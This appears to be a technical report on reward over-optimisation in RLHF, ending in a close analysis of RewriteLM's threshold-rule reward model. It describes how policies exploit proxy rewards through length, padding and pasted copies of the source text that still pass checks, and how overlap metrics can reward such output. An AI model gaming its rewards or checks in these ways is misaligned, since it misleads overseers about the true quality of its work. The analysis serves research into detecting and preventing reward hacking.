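As the outputs become rarer and more extreme, the penalty falls towards zero under the heavy tail but stays near 10 under the light tail. With a heavy-tailed reward, the sum Z in the formula for the best policy is therefore infinite for every β, so no best policy exists, however strong the penalty.

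Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty keeps raising true quality if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. In one of their counterexamples without independence, the reward is accurate for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. The highest rewards then go mostly to middling outputs with large positive errors, so optimising harder does not keep improving quality.

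In tests of two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, the reward distributions were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found none that would raise the average reward much. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by 13 units and the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

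Light-tailed errors do not explain why Gao and colleagues' curves fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors and quality are not independent, and that the features that earn undeserved reward also make the text worse. Padding would be an example. A KL penalty is not guaranteed to prevent this kind of error, though it can still limit the damage by keeping training short.

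Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tail failure. The pairwise loss does not cap the reward, but an exact rule reward is already capped. In *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), for example, a reply earns 1 if it passes checks on format, length and diversity, and 0 otherwise. Under the exponential formula, such a reward only shifts probability from failing outputs to passing ones.

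### How much of the gain is length

Gao and colleagues measured how much quality fell, but did not identify which features of the text the policy exploited. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the most obvious candidate, length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). Outputs became longer with all three sets.

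To separate length from everything else, they sorted outputs into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. They also replaced the learned reward model with a formula that used nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on commercial language models, compared the results with the SFT model's outputs on 500 prompts per set. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

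| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after training on the learned reward | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, length-only reward without KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 SFT outputs | 48% | 57% | 52% |

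The length-only reward reproduced three quarters of the gain on WebGPT and all of it on the other two sets. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight outputs gave longer text than the length-only reward did, but a lower win rate. Dropping the KL penalty on RLCD raised the average length from 98 to 163 tokens and removed nearly all of the benefit. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the model reaches the target through more descriptive writing instead. If so, a crude reward can improve text when combined with a good reference model, and a higher win rate is weak evidence that a reward model has learned what good writing is.

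The training labels had only a small bias towards longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed with the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet the correlation between a trained reward model's score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT. The likely cause is that length is easy to learn, since the examples that the reward models predicted correctly with the most confidence were largely ones where the longer answer was preferred.

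Removing the length imbalance from the data gave mixed results. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote less than the SFT model and beat the standard policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing, and on RLCD the correlation with length hardly changed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction during policy training did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Length is one of several shortcuts, so blocking it may only lead the policy to exploit another.

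### Ensembles

An ensemble of reward models can reduce errors without the developer having to identify them first. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose the five models score one output 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 7.0, and all score another output 2.5. Ranking by the mean puts the first output ahead, 3.0 to 2.5, because a single model overrates it. Ranking by the lowest score puts it behind, 1.9 to 2.5. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, with λ = 0.5, also puts it behind, 1.0 to 2.5.

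In a version of the gold-model experiment with a quarter of the labels deliberately flipped, all three ensembles improved best-of-n results by up to about 75%, and only the mean over-optimised. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious combinations also needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to avoid over-optimisation. A single reward model needed 20 times that weight, and its final policy was noticeably worse.

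An ensemble of reward models depends on its members making different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced gaming but did not end it, because all members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later proved that averaging removes independent errors, but that if the members share a bias, the policy converges to the optimal policy for the biased reward.

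### Stopping points and capped margins

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied rewards with several components, each for a different aspect of the text. Every component has a point beyond which raising it no longer improves the output. Their method finds these points and trains the policy to reach them without exceeding them.

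*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which adapts the method to a single learned reward, describes how to find such a point. Developers train policies to maximise the reward with no KL penalty, plot an independent quality score against the reward, and note where quality peaks. In the constrained training that follows, the policy stays as close as it can to the reference model while meeting a target θ for each component:

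objective = −KL(policy ‖ reference) + Σ λᵢ · (Rᵢ − θᵢ)

During training, each weight λᵢ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, rises while its component is below target and falls once the component exceeds it. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between components strongly affects where the peaks lie, so measuring each component separately can give the wrong targets. The method also needs an independent quality score.

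Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, changed the reward model's own training. With Δ as the gap between the better and the worse output's scores, they added a second term to the pairwise loss that penalises a gap near or above a cap C:

loss = −log σ(Δ) − log σ(C − Δ)

This loss is lowest when the score gap Δ is half of the cap C. The cap depends on how similar the two outputs are, measured either by a text encoder or by dividing the shorter length by the longer. With the published settings, two outputs of equal length have a cap of about 5, so training pulls their scores towards a gap of 2.5. If one output is twice as long as the other, the cap is about 15 and the target gap is 7.5.

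On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's output to a reference answer 62.3% of the time with the length-based cap, compared with 60.1% for the ordinary loss. On summarisation the figures were 71.9% and 70.5%. These gains are small, and Zhou and colleagues did not track quality during optimisation, so the results do not establish that the cap prevents over-optimisation. The length-based cap also allows the widest gaps between outputs of very different length, which is where a bias towards long text would do most harm.

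*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to fit its data while giving low scores to outputs that a policy has selected because they scored highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists bounded rewards and early stopping among the remedies, but still describes a loss of true quality as inevitable when optimisation against an imperfect proxy goes far enough. Kwa and colleagues' theorem describes an exception, but it requires the reward model's errors to be independent of quality, and no one has shown a practical reward model that meets this condition.

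### From gold models to threshold rules

A threshold rule could replace the gold model in all of these experiments. Developers would plot the pass rate against d and look for the peak. None of the studies above did this, so the values of a and b for threshold labels are unknown. The closest is *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), which built a reward by hand from features such as length, repetition and relevance, and checked whether a gold model's score rose with it.

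The peak may well come earlier with threshold labels than with labels from a gold model. A gold model can rank any two outputs, but a threshold rule can only rank a pass above a fail. No training pair compares two passing outputs, so the reward model has to extrapolate to rank them. Once most of the policy's outputs pass, most of the differences in reward that drive further training come from this extrapolation.

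Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining the reward model on fresh labels k times over the same total distance d would add b · d · log k to the gold score, if a and b stay the same in each round. Human labels make each round expensive, but a threshold rule can label the policy's latest outputs immediately and cheaply. However, retraining on these labels would narrow only the gap between the rule and the reward model.

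Ensembles have the same limit, because every member inherits the rule's mistakes. Measured stopping points are more promising for the gap between quality and the rule, because they come from a quality score outside the reward. They could replace hand-set cut-offs for edit ratio and length ratio, but developers would have to measure the two together, since a change in length forces up the edit ratio.

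Training on a length-only reward, as Singhal and colleagues did, would be the easiest of these tests to run on a rewriting system, and RewriteLM's outputs grew longer, which is a reason to run it. If readers liked the resulting rewrites as much as those produced with the full reward, the entailment and edit terms would be contributing little.

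## May 2023: RewriteLM trains a reward model on threshold labels

In May 2023, Google Research released RewriteLM, a language model that rewrites passages on request. Shu and colleagues trained it with the three steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they used a threshold rule to compare outputs so that the reward model needed no human comparisons. They based the rule on faults that users dislike, mainly invented content and rewrites that barely change the source.

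### From sampled outputs to training pairs

The SFT model was trained on 24,384 example rewrites. About three quarters came from Wikipedia's revision history, and their instructions were either an editor's summary of the change or a model's description of it. For the rest, language models wrote both the instruction and the rewrite. The Wikipedia rewrites have an average length ratio of 0.90 and an average edit ratio of 0.70. The synthetic rewrites average 2.10 and 1.78, so about a quarter of the examples already train the model to write roughly twice as much as the source.

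The researchers then produced training data for the reward model:

1. They sampled prompts, each an instruction with a source text, and collected outputs for them from both the pretrained language model and the SFT model.
2. They applied the threshold rule to every output.
3. They discarded any prompt whose outputs all passed or all failed.
4. For each remaining prompt, they took the top-ranked outputs among those that passed and among those that failed, ranking them by their probability during sampling.
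5. They fine-tuned an existing reward model on these pairs with the pairwise loss.

An output gets the label 1 if it passes every test that applies to it, and 0 if it fails any of them.

| Test | An output fails if |
|---|---|
| Amount of change | the edit ratio is below 1.2 |
| Invented content | the forward entailment score is below 0.7 |
| Missing content | the reverse entailment score is below 0.7 |
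| Length, for requests to shorten | the length ratio is above 0.6 |
| Length, for requests to elaborate | the length ratio is below 2 |

These cut-offs come from the published conference version. The first version describes the ranking only in words and has looser length conditions, below 1 for requests to be concise and above 1 for requests to add information.

The pretrained model affects the labels because its outputs tend to be long. On Shu and colleagues' benchmark, they average 5.87 times the length of the source, compared with 1.61 times for the SFT model. Outputs that long easily pass the test for amount of change, so any that also pass the entailment check can become winning examples.

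Whether a length test applies depends on keywords in the instruction. The benchmark includes the request "Give a detailed and concise description of the Wollyleaf bush", which could match keywords for both elaborating and shortening. An output would then have to be both at least twice as long as the source and at most 0.6 times as long. "Rewrite to haiku" probably matches neither set of keywords, although it asks for a very short text.

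The researchers fine-tuned a reward model already trained on general-purpose preference data. They considered this fine-tuning crucial because the earlier data did not focus on open-ended rewriting.

### What the printed cut-offs reward

Shu and colleagues do not discuss how the cut-offs interact. The consequences below follow from the printed numbers by arithmetic.

No shortened text can pass, because an output shorter than its source has an edit ratio of at most 1.0. Every output for a shortening request therefore gets the label 0, and the researchers' procedure discards the prompt. The reward model never trains on a shortening request that the keywords recognise. It can learn about such requests only from other tasks, where every winning text is at least a fifth longer than its source.

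A fifth is only the minimum, for an output that keeps none of the source's words in place. If turning the source into the output requires no deletions, then:

edit ratio = length ratio − share of source words kept

The more of the source's wording a rewrite keeps, the longer it has to be to pass. A rewrite that keeps half of the source's words needs a length ratio of 1.7, and one that keeps all of them needs 2.2. This suits editing poorly, because a careful editor often leaves most of a good passage unchanged.

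The printed rule has no test for repetition, so an output that pastes the source three times could pass. Its length ratio is 3.0, and its edit ratio is 2.0 because the two extra copies count as insertions. (Two copies would fail, with an edit ratio of 1.0.) The output contains the same information as the source, so each text entails the other. If the classifier gives high entailment scores, the output passes for every request except one to shorten.

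Most human-written rewrites do badly by comparison. The table gives averages for the reference rewrites in the benchmark.

| Request | Edit ratio | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Make more formal | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| Paraphrase | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Shorten | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Elaborate | 1.34 | 2.07 |
| Mixed requests, Wikipedia texts | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Mixed requests, other texts | 0.82 | 1.18 |

Only the elaborations reach the minimum edit ratio on average. Some rewrites in the other categories will pass, but a typical one fails. The instructions asked writers to change as many words as possible while preserving the content, but their paraphrases averaged an edit ratio of only 0.54. Their shortened texts averaged 0.80 of the source's length, so a typical one would also fail the length limit of 0.6.

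Both sample rewrites that Shu and colleagues use to introduce the task would also fail the edit test. The source is a clumsy 111-word passage about feeding children. One rewrite makes it easier to understand in 95 words and the other summarises it in 33, so neither can have an edit ratio above 1.0. The 95-word version also lists fruits as a food group, which the source does not mention. An accurate entailment classifier should reject it for that mistake, but it would fail the edit test even without the mistake.

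Some requests need only a few changes, such as the benchmark instruction to change a name to Horton Beach throughout the text. A correct answer replaces only a few words, so its edit ratio is close to zero. The new name is also missing from the source, which should lower the forward entailment score. If another output for such a prompt passes because it is long and repetitive, the pair trains the reward model to prefer the repetitive text to the correct answer.

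The tests also conflict for elaboration, where the output has to be at least twice as long as the source, yet everything in it should follow from the source. Restating the same points satisfies both conditions, while adding a real detail risks failing the forward entailment test. The conflict is not absolute, because human elaborations in the benchmark have an average forward score of 0.92.

### Whether the edit cut-off is a misprint

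The rule sets a length limit for shortened text but also makes shortened text impossible to accept. This looks like a mistake, though it may be only in the published text. However, Shu and colleagues give 1.2 in both a revised preprint and the conference paper, and the number is not absurd for some of their data. The synthetic rewrites have an average edit ratio of 1.78, and the first version of the paper draws the reward model's prompts from that set.

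The cut-off could also be in a different unit. In the paper's results table, the final model's edit ratio is below the lowest possible value, which is its length ratio minus 1. Other models' edit ratios are also too low, while the human averages fit the definition.

| Outputs | Length ratio | Lowest possible edit ratio | Reported edit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewriteLM, final model | 1.91 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
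| RewriteLM, final model, elaboration only | 4.22 | 3.22 | 0.74 |
| Pretrained PaLM 2 | 5.87 | 4.87 | 1.22 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 4.28 | 3.28 | 0.71 |
| Human references | 1.12 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

For the four sets of model outputs, the reported ratio is between a fifth and a third of the lowest possible value. Shu and colleagues define the ratio as a word-level distance divided by the length of the source, but don't give the unit of length. They may have divided by the number of characters, which would produce ratios roughly this low, but this is only a guess.

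If the cut-off of 1.2 were in the unit of the results table, it would be even stricter and so harder to explain. Only the pretrained PaLM 2 averages that much, and its outputs are nearly six times as long as their sources. A cut-off of 0.12 in the table's unit, misprinted as 1.2, would fit better. It corresponds to a word-level edit ratio of about 0.6, which is close to the human average of 0.71. Nothing in the paper confirms this explanation.

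The answer matters much more for good rewrites that fail the rule than for bad ones that pass. With a minimum edit ratio of 0.6, many ordinary paraphrases and some shortened texts would pass. Two or three pasted copies of the source would still pass for every request except one to shorten the text. The rule has no maximum edit ratio, although Shu and colleagues write that the ratio should be neither too high nor too low.

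### The same rule as an exact reward and as a learned one

The researchers could have skipped the reward model and paid the policy 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Under a KL penalty, the two choices lead to different policies. The best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(R/β), so for any two outputs A and B:

new ratio of A to B = old ratio × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β)

An exact rule reward gives every passing output the same R, so the exponential is 1 for any two passing outputs and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Training moves probability from failing outputs to passing ones in proportion to their original probabilities. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the original model restricted to passing outputs. This restricted model has the smallest KL divergence from the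 original of any policy that produces only passing outputs.

A learned reward also ranks the passing outputs against each other, although no training pair compared them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the SFT model has three possible outputs for a prompt:

| Output | Probability before training | Quality | Threshold label | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
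| Good long rewrite | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Padded copy | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |

In the two possible training pairs, the good long rewrite and the padded copy each win against the faithful rewrite. The learned rewards match both results, but they also rank the padded copy above the good long rewrite. This is a plausible extrapolation if winning texts tend to be longer and contain more changes.

With β = 0.2, the exact rule reward multiplies the probability of each passing output by e^5, or about 148. After rescaling, the faithful rewrite has a probability of 0.02, the good long rewrite 0.82 and the padded copy 0.16. The learned reward multiplies the probability of the good long rewrite by e^10 (about 22,000) and that of the padded copy by e^15 (about 3.3 million), so the padded copy has a probability of 0.97 after rescaling. Average quality before training was 0.80.

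| β | Padded copies, exact rule | Quality, exact rule | Padded copies, learned reward | Quality, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 0.79 | 8% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.79 | 28% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.79 | 58% | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.78 | 97% | 0.22 |

The learned rewards span three points and the exact ones only one, so the same β does not apply the same pressure to both. However, this difference in scale does not explain the difference in quality. If the exact reward gave 3 points for a pass, quality at β = 0.2 would still be 0.78, because good long rewrites would still outnumber padded copies five to one. With the learned reward, the two would be equally common if the padded copy scored only 0.32 points higher.

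The pairwise loss does not limit the size of such score gaps. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, in which the predicted preference probabilities converge to 1. It proposes a training objective that limits the growth of the score gap as these probabilities approach 1.

The exact rule reward does not improve the writing in this example either. It triples the share of padded copies and nearly eliminates the faithful rewrite, which was a good answer. The result is tolerable only because the SFT model rarely wrote padded copies. If the SFT model had written them 25% of the time and good long rewrites 5% of the time, the exact rule reward at β = 0.2 would have cut average quality from 0.66 to 0.32.

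Real training may also miss the best policy. A neural network cannot represent every distribution, and Dymetman argues that lowering β then tends to concentrate the policy on a few passing outputs. In a toy problem with five outputs, three of which pass, one policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the passing outputs in their original proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. At small β (below about 0.06 in this example), the second policy scores higher because its extra five points of pass rate outweigh its larger KL penalty. In a rewriting system, the output a policy can produce most reliably might well be formulaic.

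Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, identify another way an exact 0-or-1 reward can go wrong. The same parameters produce all of a policy's outputs, so an update that makes good passing outputs more likely can make bad passing outputs even more likely. The bad ones also contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the passing outputs, so growth in that share can reinforce itself. In an experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell. Moya and colleagues assume a checker that accepts every correct answer. The printed RewriteLM rule also rejects many good rewrites, so training on it could eliminate those from the policy's outputs too.

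They also prove that no monitor can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted output were correct. In their experiments, a correction based on outside checks of some accepted outputs reduced the errors and increased correctness. For rewriting, a reader would usually do the outside check.

### The case for a learned reward

The same example shows how a learned reward could do better than the rule. Suppose the reward model gives the good long rewrite 3 points and the padded copy 2. At β = 0.2, average quality rises to 0.90, which the exact rule reward cannot reach at any β because it gives both outputs the same score. The outcome depends on how the reward model ranks outputs that pass the rule.

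There is reason to expect the reward model to rank outputs sensibly even when the rule treats them as equal. Shu and colleagues started from a reward model that had already learned general preferences, and people comparing texts would seldom choose three pasted copies of a paragraph. If fine-tuning leaves those preferences mostly intact, the model can use them to rank such outputs. It also takes the whole instruction as input, so it may favour a polite rewrite when the user requests one, which the rule cannot do.

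A learned score can also soften the rule's thresholds. A rewrite with an entailment score of 0.69 fails and one with 0.71 passes, though the difference is probably noise in the classifier. A network that learns from many such cases may give the two similar scores. It can also give partial credit. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues that a binary reward is too coarse for responses that meet some requirements but not others. A reward that applied the printed rule exactly would be 0 for every attempt at a recognised shortening request, so the policy would learn nothing from those requests. A reward model would at least give the attempts different scores.

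Partial credit does not require a learned model, however. *RLDE* (2026), a document-editing system, subtracts a penalty proportional to the shortfall when semantic similarity falls below 0.85 or the length ratio falls below 0.80. Three months after RewriteLM, an overlapping Google team replaced the trained reward model with a weighted sum of similar measurements in *Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

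The argument from general preferences is stronger, because a formula built from edit distance, entailment and length doesn't include such preferences. But the threshold labels can contradict them. Whenever a padded output passes and a concise, faithful one fails, fine-tuning on that pair raises the reward model's score for padding. The selection step may limit this by choosing outputs that were probable during sampling, which should exclude most bizarre texts. But it also leaves the reward model with little evidence about the extreme outputs that a policy may produce later in training.

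A developer could avoid the contradiction by leaving the general-purpose reward model unchanged and counting its score only for outputs that pass the rule. The policy could still exploit the reward model's errors, but threshold labels would not have trained that model to favour padding.

Shu and colleagues do not report how their reward model ranks passing outputs, though a direct test would take little work. Developers could take good rewrites that pass the rule, add padded copies of the same sources that also pass, and have the reward model score both sets before and after fine-tuning. If the padded copies' scores rose relative to those of the good rewrites, the threshold labels would be weakening the reward model's original preferences.

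## What RewriteLM's own results show about gaming

Shu and colleagues tested three versions of the same language model, PaLM 2-S, on their benchmark of 1,629 rewriting requests:

- The SFT model learned only from example rewrites.
- The general-reward policy is the SFT model after reinforcement learning with the general-purpose reward model.
- The threshold-label policy is the SFT model after reinforcement learning with that reward model fine-tuned on threshold labels.

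As far as the paper describes them, the two policies differ only in the reward model, so the difference between their results estimates the effect of the threshold labels. Comparing the SFT model with the general-reward policy gives an estimate of the effect of reinforcement learning without those labels.

Shu and colleagues point out that the threshold-label policy beats the general-reward policy on nearly every metric, and conclude that the labels are valuable. They do not use their tables to look for gaming. The results look more mixed when the three models are treated as a controlled comparison.

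### Length

The table gives average length ratios for each type of request.

| Request | SFT model | General-reward policy | Threshold-label policy | Human references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make more formal | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Shorten | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Elaborate | 3.84 | 4.23 | 4.22 | 2.07 |
| Mixed requests, Wikipedia texts | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.98 |
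| Mixed requests, other texts | 2.36 | 2.59 | 2.92 | 1.18 |
| All | 1.61 | 1.72 | 1.91 | 1.12 |

The threshold labels had their largest relative effect on two kinds of request that do not call for longer text. Paraphrases grew from the same length as their sources to 37% longer, and shortened texts grew from 69% of the source's length to 94%. Weighted by the number of examples, however, the mixed requests on other texts account for just over half of the rise in the overall length ratio from 1.72 to 1.91.

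Threshold labels do not explain why elaborations grew longer. Their length rose from 3.84 to 4.23 times the source with the general reward model, and adding the labels barely changed that figure. Singhal and colleagues found that other reward models also favoured longer outputs. The SFT model's elaborations already averaged well above the rule's minimum length, so the length test would seldom have determined whether one passed.

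The rule's minimum edit ratio would explain why paraphrases grew longer, since an output needs extra length to reach it. But the same minimum applies to requests for a more formal text, and those outputs hardly grew. The SFT model's outputs for these requests may have varied too little for reinforcement learning to change them much, though the paper has no data on this.

Some of the extra length on shortening requests may also have been a correction, since the SFT model and the general-reward policy cut more than the human writers did. A few very long outputs could also have raised the average. With 102 shortening requests, eight outputs at four times the source's length would raise the average length ratio from 0.69 to 0.94, even if the other 94 stayed as short as before. The published averages therefore can't distinguish a policy that fails badly on 8% of requests from one that barely shortens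 anything.

### Measures inside and outside the rule

The threshold rule includes entailment in both directions, so training on its labels should raise entailment scores. SARI, GLEU and Updated-ROUGE compare the output with a human rewrite, which the rule never uses.

| Measure | SFT model | General-reward policy | Threshold-label policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward entailment, all requests | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
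| Reverse entailment, all requests | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| SARI, all requests | 40.92 | 40.97 | 40.66 |
| GLEU, all requests | 9.64 | 9.43 | 9.64 |
| Updated-ROUGE, all requests | 39.36 | 39.36 | 40.10 |
| Reverse entailment, mixed requests on other texts | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SARI, mixed requests on other texts | 36.85 | 36.85 | 35.16 |
| GLEU, mixed requests on other texts | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.47 |
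| Updated-ROUGE, mixed requests on other texts | 25.42 | 25.55 | 26.32 |

Reverse entailment rose by 0.06 with the threshold labels, three times the rise with the general reward model. This is weak evidence of better writing, because Shu and colleagues appear to have used the same classifier for the labels and the evaluation. The metrics that the threshold rule doesn't use barely changed overall. The threshold-label policy has the lowest SARI of the three models and ties with the SFT model on GLEU. Shu and colleagues nevertheless list both among the metrics on which it scores highest.

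Overall SARI dropped slightly, mainly because it fell by 1.7 points on the mixed requests on other texts, the group that includes instructions such as turning a passage into a haiku or bullet points. Across the other five groups combined, it rose by about 0.3 points.

The other scores for that group suggest what went wrong. Updated-ROUGE rose, but it measures recall, so extra text cannot easily lower it. GLEU, which measures precision and penalises outputs for keeping source text that the human writer changed, fell by a fifth. BLEU, the older precision measure on which GLEU is based, has no such penalty and rose from 9.66 to 10.28. If the policy had only added new, irrelevant words, BLEU should have fallen too. The scores are consistent with outputs that kept more of the source, including parts the model was told to change. However, the differences are small, and the paper gives no error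 margins.

The elaboration results are the best evidence for the labels. Reverse entailment rose from 0.55 to 0.77 with no change in average length, so the policy covered more of the source without writing more. SARI rose from 32.39 to 33.25 and Updated-ROUGE from 18.13 to 20.15. The policy's forward entailment score of 0.99 is less reassuring, because human elaborations half as long score 0.92. Either the policy wrote more than four times as much text as the source while adding almost no information, or the classifier missed invented content. The SFT model had a milder form of the same problem, scoring 0.93 at 3.84 times the source's length.

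### How retained text raises overlap scores

Shortening is the hardest result to interpret. The threshold-label policy cut much less than the general-reward policy, yet it matched the human rewrites better on every overlap score. SARI rose from 38.40 to 39.50, GLEU from 10.39 to 11.84 and Updated-ROUGE from 44.64 to 46.75. This may be a real improvement, since reverse entailment also rose, from 0.84 to 0.92, and the general-reward policy had been dropping content. The human writers did better on both length and reverse entailment, scoring 1.00 at 80% of the source's length.

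The higher overlap scores could also come from leaving more of the source in place. Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Excision Score*, explain why such scores are unreliable for edited text. If a model is told to replace a short phrase in a long passage and inserts the wrong one, its output still matches the reference everywhere else. As the passage gets longer, BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores approach their maximum, even though the edit is entirely wrong. In one benchmark for updating facts, copying the source unchanged earned a ROUGE score of 77.4.

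SARI is harder to game because it also compares the output with the source, but one of its three terms rewards keeping source words that the reference also keeps. When the source and reference share most of their text, this term is close to its maximum whatever the model does, so a copy of the source can get up to a third of the full score.

A made-up shortening request shows how this can reverse a ranking. The source has 100 different words. The human writer removes 25 of them and adds 5 new ones, which gives a reference of 80 words. The first output removes only 6 words, all of which the human also removed. The second removes 30, 10 of which the human also removed. Neither output adds any words. For simplicity, the scores count only single words, and each term is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

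| Output | Length | Keep term | Delete term | Add term | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 100 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Light trim | 94 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0 | 42 |
| Real shortening | 70 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0 | 37 |

The light trim scores higher although it hardly shortens the text. A passage can be cut in many ways, so an output with more cuts has more places where it can differ from the human writer's version. The version of SARI that Gruzinov and colleagues describe scores deletions by precision alone. This widens the gap to 63 against 36, because the human writer also made every deletion in the light trim.

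This mechanism may not explain the whole gain on shortening. If the policy had only kept more of the source, its outputs would be closer to the source, but the reported edit ratio rose from 0.12 to 0.16. The unit of these ratios is uncertain, but the direction of the change should still be informative. A mixture of lightly trimmed texts and a few very long ones would raise both the length and the edit ratio, and could also raise SARI.

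Gruzinov and colleagues propose removing the text common to source, reference and output before calculating SARI. On a set of code repairs, the resulting score correlated at 0.64 with whether the code passed its tests, compared with 0.57 for ordinary SARI. On a second set with larger edits, the scores did not differ significantly. The researchers designed the method for small revisions and explicitly exclude free rewriting, so it would suit RewriteLM's shortened texts better than its elaborations.

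### The drop on grammatical correction

The largest fall in any score was on *EditEval*, a collection of mostly sentence-level editing tasks that Shu and colleagues used in addition to their own benchmark. One of its test sets, JFLEG, contains ungrammatical sentences from an English exam, each with four human corrections. Sources and corrections both average about 17 words. *EditEval* (Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues, 2024) also reports the scores for an unchanged copy of the source.

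| Output on JFLEG | GLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 40.5 | 26.7 |
| Pretrained PaLM 2 | 2.2 | 36.1 |
| SFT model | 40.4 | 57.0 |
| Threshold-label policy | 22.9 | 55.0 |

The threshold-label policy scored 43% lower on GLEU than the SFT model, and far lower than simply copying the input unchanged. Its SARI score fell by only 2 points, so it was probably still making most of the right corrections.

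Extra text would explain both changes. If an output contains the right correction followed by words that match nothing, its precision falls roughly in proportion to its length. Outputs about 1.8 times as long as the SFT model's, or roughly 13 extra words for a 17-word sentence, would be enough to produce the drop in GLEU. In SARI, new words lower only the term for additions, because the other two terms concern words from the source. The pretrained model fits this explanation. It tends to write very long outputs, and on JFLEG its GLEU score is almost zero while its SARI score is higher than that of an unchanged copy of the source.

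Needless rewording could also lower GLEU, because replacing correct words with synonyms loses matches with the reference. The threshold rule favours outputs that change the source text a lot. Output lengths on JFLEG would help to distinguish this from padding, but the paper doesn't report them.

Shu and colleagues did not report JFLEG results for the general-reward policy, so reinforcement learning with the general reward model, rather than the threshold labels, might have caused some or all of the drop. They do not discuss the drop, and conclude that the model keeps its ability to handle single sentences. Their other EditEval results support that conclusion. SARI fell by 0.4 points on one of the five remaining test sets and rose by up to 2.7 points on the other four. But JFLEG is the only one of the six test sets for which they report a precision measure, so padding could have gone unnoticed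 on the others.

It is difficult to choose between SARI and GLEU. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues found that common editing metrics often correlate poorly with each other. On JFLEG, an unedited copy of the input and the SFT model's output have almost the same GLEU score, although their SARI scores differ by 30 points. GLEU is evidently a poor measure of how many errors a model corrects, but it can still help detect surplus text.

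### Human ratings

Five experts gave the 0-to-2 ratings on 80 randomly chosen requests. They rated the SFT model and the threshold-label policy, but not the general-reward policy.

| Criterion | SFT model | Threshold-label policy | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction success | 1.641 | 1.648 | 1.833 |
| Content preservation | 1.777 | 1.835 | 1.949 |
| Factuality | 1.927 | 1.959 | 1.985 |
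| Coherence | 2.000 | 1.985 | 1.990 |
| Fluency | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.990 |
| Average | 1.869 | 1.886 | 1.949 |

These ratings are the best evidence that the training did no serious harm, because the experts would have marked down obvious nonsense. The ratings improved for content preservation and factuality, the two qualities that the rule measures through entailment, so the entailment scores at least partly reflected something that readers could also see.

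Instruction success rose by only 0.007. If all five experts rated every output, that equals about three of 400 ratings moving up by one step. The model had the most room to improve at following the instruction, where it scored almost 0.2 below the human rewrites, and the rule mostly leaves this quality out.

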